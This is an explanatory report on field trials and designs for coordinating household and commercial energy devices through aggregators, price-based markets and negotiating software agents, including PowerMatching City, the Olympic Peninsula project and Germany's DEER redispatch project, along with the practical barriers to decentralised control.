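In one of the group's projects, at the Altenwerder container terminal in Hamburg, 90 battery-powered vehicles and 18 charging stations could provide about 4 MW of reserve, but only if the containers keep moving. A program forecasts how many vehicles and stations the terminal can spare in each 15-minute interval. Next Kraftwerke, a virtual power plant operator, then markets their flexibility centrally, without any bargaining between vehicles.

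In November 2021, the grid operator TenneT (2021) announced a pilot with be.storaged, the company that had led the battery swarm work. Local agents would join batteries into a swarm, and be.storaged would offer the batteries' spare flexibility to TenneT through a shared data platform to relieve overloaded lines.

### Households that traded by price

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested price-based agents in the Olympic Peninsula project, which ran in 2006 and 2007 with 112 homes in Washington State. Some of the homes took part in a market that set a new price every five minutes. Their thermostats bid for electricity according to how much comfort the owners were willing to trade for savings, and owners could override them. The laboratory reported that participants saved about 10% on their bills on average. The market also kept the group's power use below a set limit in all but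 one five-minute interval.

In the Netherlands, researchers tested PowerMatcher, in which devices send bids up a tree and receive a price. *Field tests applying multi-agent technology for distributed control* covers two early trials. In one, flexible industrial and residential devices reduced the imbalance from variable sources such as wind by more than 40%. The other joined small heat and power units in homes into a virtual power plant to lower local peaks. It had ten units of 1 kW each, so its full output would have been a tenth of today's minimum bid on European wholesale markets.

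PowerMatching City, in the Groningen suburb of Hoogkerk, combined more kinds of equipment. According to *PowerMatching City II* (2013), by the Dutch government agency RVO, the first phase began in 2009 with 22 households, which had heat and power units, hybrid heat pumps, solar panels, smart appliances and two electric cars. The second phase had 40 households, ten electric cars and two smart transformers.

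The project's organisers announced in 2015 that it had shown smart energy systems to be technically feasible. Flexiblepower's *PowerMatching city results* (2015) adds that net gains from the Dutch consumer market could reach €3.5 billion, partly because grid operators could avoid investments and suppliers could buy electricity more cheaply. This figure is a projection from a model, not a saving measured on the bills of the forty households, which were too few to demonstrate a gain of that size. *PowerMatching City Phase-II* (Klaassen, van Gerwen and colleagues, 2019) lists such a model as a separate step after the evaluation of the trial.

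In surveys and interviews, the households said they valued feedback on costs most. They preferred automatic control, although running appliances by hand felt more rewarding. They also liked to use their own electricity, even when selling it would have been cheaper or greener.

Grid charges can lead households to keep energy they would otherwise sell to neighbours. Bliek, van den Noort and colleagues, in *PowerMatching City, a living lab smart grid demonstration*, found that a transport tariff partly separates the market inside a home from the local market, which leaves less flexibility for the grid. Suppose a household has a spare kilowatt-hour that is worth 12 cents to its own heat pump and 15 cents to a neighbour's car. Without a tariff, the household sells it to the neighbour. If transport costs 5 cents, the household would receive at most 10 cents, so it uses the energy in its heat pump.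 This makes sense if the tariff reflects a real cost of using the line at that moment, but if the line has spare capacity, a fixed tariff prevents a useful trade.

In a later Dutch trial in Heerhugowaard, an aggregator directly controlled solar panels, heat pumps, fuel cells and electric boilers in 201 households. Another trial, a smart grid with heat pumps in The Hague, dates from 2016. *Couperus Smart Grid* (2024), a case study from the International Energy Agency's heat pump programme (HPT TCP), reports that the project showed such technology can reduce peak load and imbalance.

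### How operators coordinate devices today

In commercial virtual power plants, one operator generally collects data from the devices and sends them commands. The American plants in Padullaparti's overview work this way. Fraunhofer IEE, a German institute for energy economics, offers software that similarly pools, controls and monitors plants in real time, and sells their power and balancing reserve.

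Tariffs coordinate other devices without negotiation. German suppliers have had to offer tariffs linked to wholesale prices since January 2025. To prevent local peaks like those in Hirth's simulation, German grid operators may throttle newly installed heat pumps and car chargers to 4.2 kW each when the local grid is close to its limit. This throttling is crude compared with a negotiated schedule, but operators can impose it without waiting for agreement.

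In a local flexibility market, a grid operator announces that a line is about to overload, and owners or aggregators offer to change their schedules for payment. Next Kraftwerke describes a German test that linked two such markets, from the projects C/sells and enera, and controlled real plants across the areas of three grid operators. *Abschlussbericht Peak*, the final report of the German project PEAK, describes a broader design in which agents trade for households on two markets, one for energy between neighbours and one for flexibility that prevents overloads.

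Much of the recent German work concerns redispatch, in which grid operators change the planned output of plants to protect lines and transformers. The rules known as Redispatch 2.0 leave out very small plants, as the Oldenburg institute OFFIS explains in *Dezentraler Redispatch (DEER)*. DEER was a project from 2022 to 2025 that tried to include them. OFFIS, TenneT and be.storaged all took part. Its design has five steps:

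1. An agent at each device calculates how far the device can depart from its plan without letting its owner down.
2. An aggregator pools this flexibility and offers it on a market.
3. The grid operator buys what it needs.
4. The aggregator's obligation is divided among the devices.
5. The grid operator checks that they delivered.

Only the fourth step allows agents to negotiate with one another, and the project lets a cloud computer carry out that step instead. Negotiation between agents has a much smaller role here than COHDA's developers intended.

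The DEER project produced working software but little field evidence. *A multi-agent approach with verifiable and data-sovereign information flows for decentralizing redispatch* (2025) tests the main steps in a prototype and leaves field testing to later work. *Dezentraler Redispatch*, a closing summary by UBIMET, the project's weather-forecasting partner, also describes a prototype of the whole system. *Agent-Based Flexibility Aggregation for a Distributed Redispatch* (Radtke, Stark and Holly, 2026) presents the method agents use to calculate flexibility on small local computers. The method so far covers batteries and heat pumps, with other devices to be added later.

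Other recent systems also place agents between the device and an aggregator. *Edge-Agenten und Datenintermediäre als Enabler für flexible Energiesysteme* (Gnam, Fabianek and colleagues) describes a local agent program that measures and controls an inverter and a battery and passes data to the aggregator's platform. *Simulation and Prototyping of Grid-Edge Agents for active Flexibility Provision* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports on prototypes that offer household flexibility to intraday markets. Such agents mainly translate between a device and a market, so a rise in the number of "energy agents" is not evidence that more devices negotiate with each other.

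The battery swarm is the closest of these systems to commercial negotiation, but even there, one company sells the flexibility and deals with the grid operator.

### What stands between a simulation and daily use

A meter can show what a device did, but not what it would have done otherwise. Suppose a battery planned to charge at 3 kW and drops to 1 kW at the grid operator's request, a reduction of 2 kW. If its agent had claimed a plan of 5 kW, the same meter reading would suggest a reduction of 4 kW. Agents that control their own forecasts could exploit this, and negotiation alone doesn't stop them. The DEER researchers propose cryptographic proofs that show a statement is correct without revealing the underlying data. Such a proof can confirm that an agent calculated its plan from certain data, but someone still has to trust the data and the method.

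**Communication standards.** The 14 DESIGNETZ projects came from different industries, and Erlemeyer and colleagues concluded that interfaces need standardising and should carry only strictly necessary data. Standards for small devices are still being developed. *How Redispatch 3.0 can make better use of flexibility* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, announced a draft on using heat pumps, cars, batteries and solar panels to relieve the grid. According to OFFIS's *Redispatch 3.0*, the research project behind the draft also planned one urban and one rural field test and examined how to connect devices through smart meters.

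A central aggregator only has to communicate with each device, whereas COHDA agents from different manufacturers would also have to communicate with one another and follow the same rules for ranking configurations and breaking ties.

Someone has to pay when the plant misses its target. If a 3 kW unit fails for an hour and the imbalance costs 20 cents per kWh, the bill is 60 cents, which is far too little to justify investigating whether the device, its owner, the network or another agent's message was at fault. An aggregator can spread such losses over thousands of customers. A group of equal agents with no aggregator would need a contract that does the same, and a company to guarantee it.

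In Hinrichs and Sonnenschein's design, households still sign contracts with an energy service provider, which supplies the infrastructure and connects them to the market. COHDA replaces only the provider's scheduling software.

Market rules written for large plants can make small ones unprofitable, whatever negotiation protocol they use. In a Finnish demonstration that Astero and colleagues describe, a battery that sold frequency reserve had to be able to deliver for at least 30 minutes, although most disturbances are shorter. It therefore needed at least 0.5 MWh of storage for every megawatt sold. At the prices of the time, the battery would have taken more than eight years to recover its initial cost.

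**The cost of local controllers.** Schrage and colleagues designed mango to run on low-end hardware, and many inverters and heat pumps already contain a small computer. The hardware may therefore cost less than keeping thousands of agents secure and up to date. Small devices earn little to cover these costs. If a household's flexibility were worth €40 a year and a controller cost €120 to install and €20 a year to maintain, it would take six years to break even.

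### Is central aggregation enough?

Operators have good reasons to keep a central aggregator. It already exists and holds the contracts, and regulators and grid operators know whom to contact when something goes wrong. Central software can also solve scheduling problems quickly once it has the data, as the earlier comparison with COHDA's run times suggests. It doesn't need precise information about every device, either. Erlemeyer and colleagues expect one provider's departure from its plan to matter less as the number of devices grows.

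They add that this holds less well for relieving the grid, where a single device can strongly affect an overloaded line. On low-voltage lines, operators would need good forecasts for individual units, which are hard to make. Local knowledge is most useful there, because a household's agent can find out that the car has to leave at seven, while a remote aggregator may not.

Supporters of decentralised control also argue that grid operators and aggregators shouldn't have to handle every device's data. DEER's partners expect a system without central control of each plant to scale better and be more robust. The crashes in DESIGNETZ support the concern about data traffic, but that system also used COHDA, so the crashes can't be blamed on central scheduling alone.

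These arguments make a good case for calculating flexibility locally. The case for also letting agents negotiate the final schedule is weaker, because an aggregator could collect a short summary of each device's flexibility and divide the work itself. Negotiation would have an advantage where owners refuse to share even that summary, where the link to the aggregator often fails, or where the devices belong to several companies that don't trust a common operator. This advantage still has to be shown in the field. A direct test would have a central planner and negotiating agents control the same devices in alternate weeks, and would compare the power delivered, the owners' complaints and the running costs.
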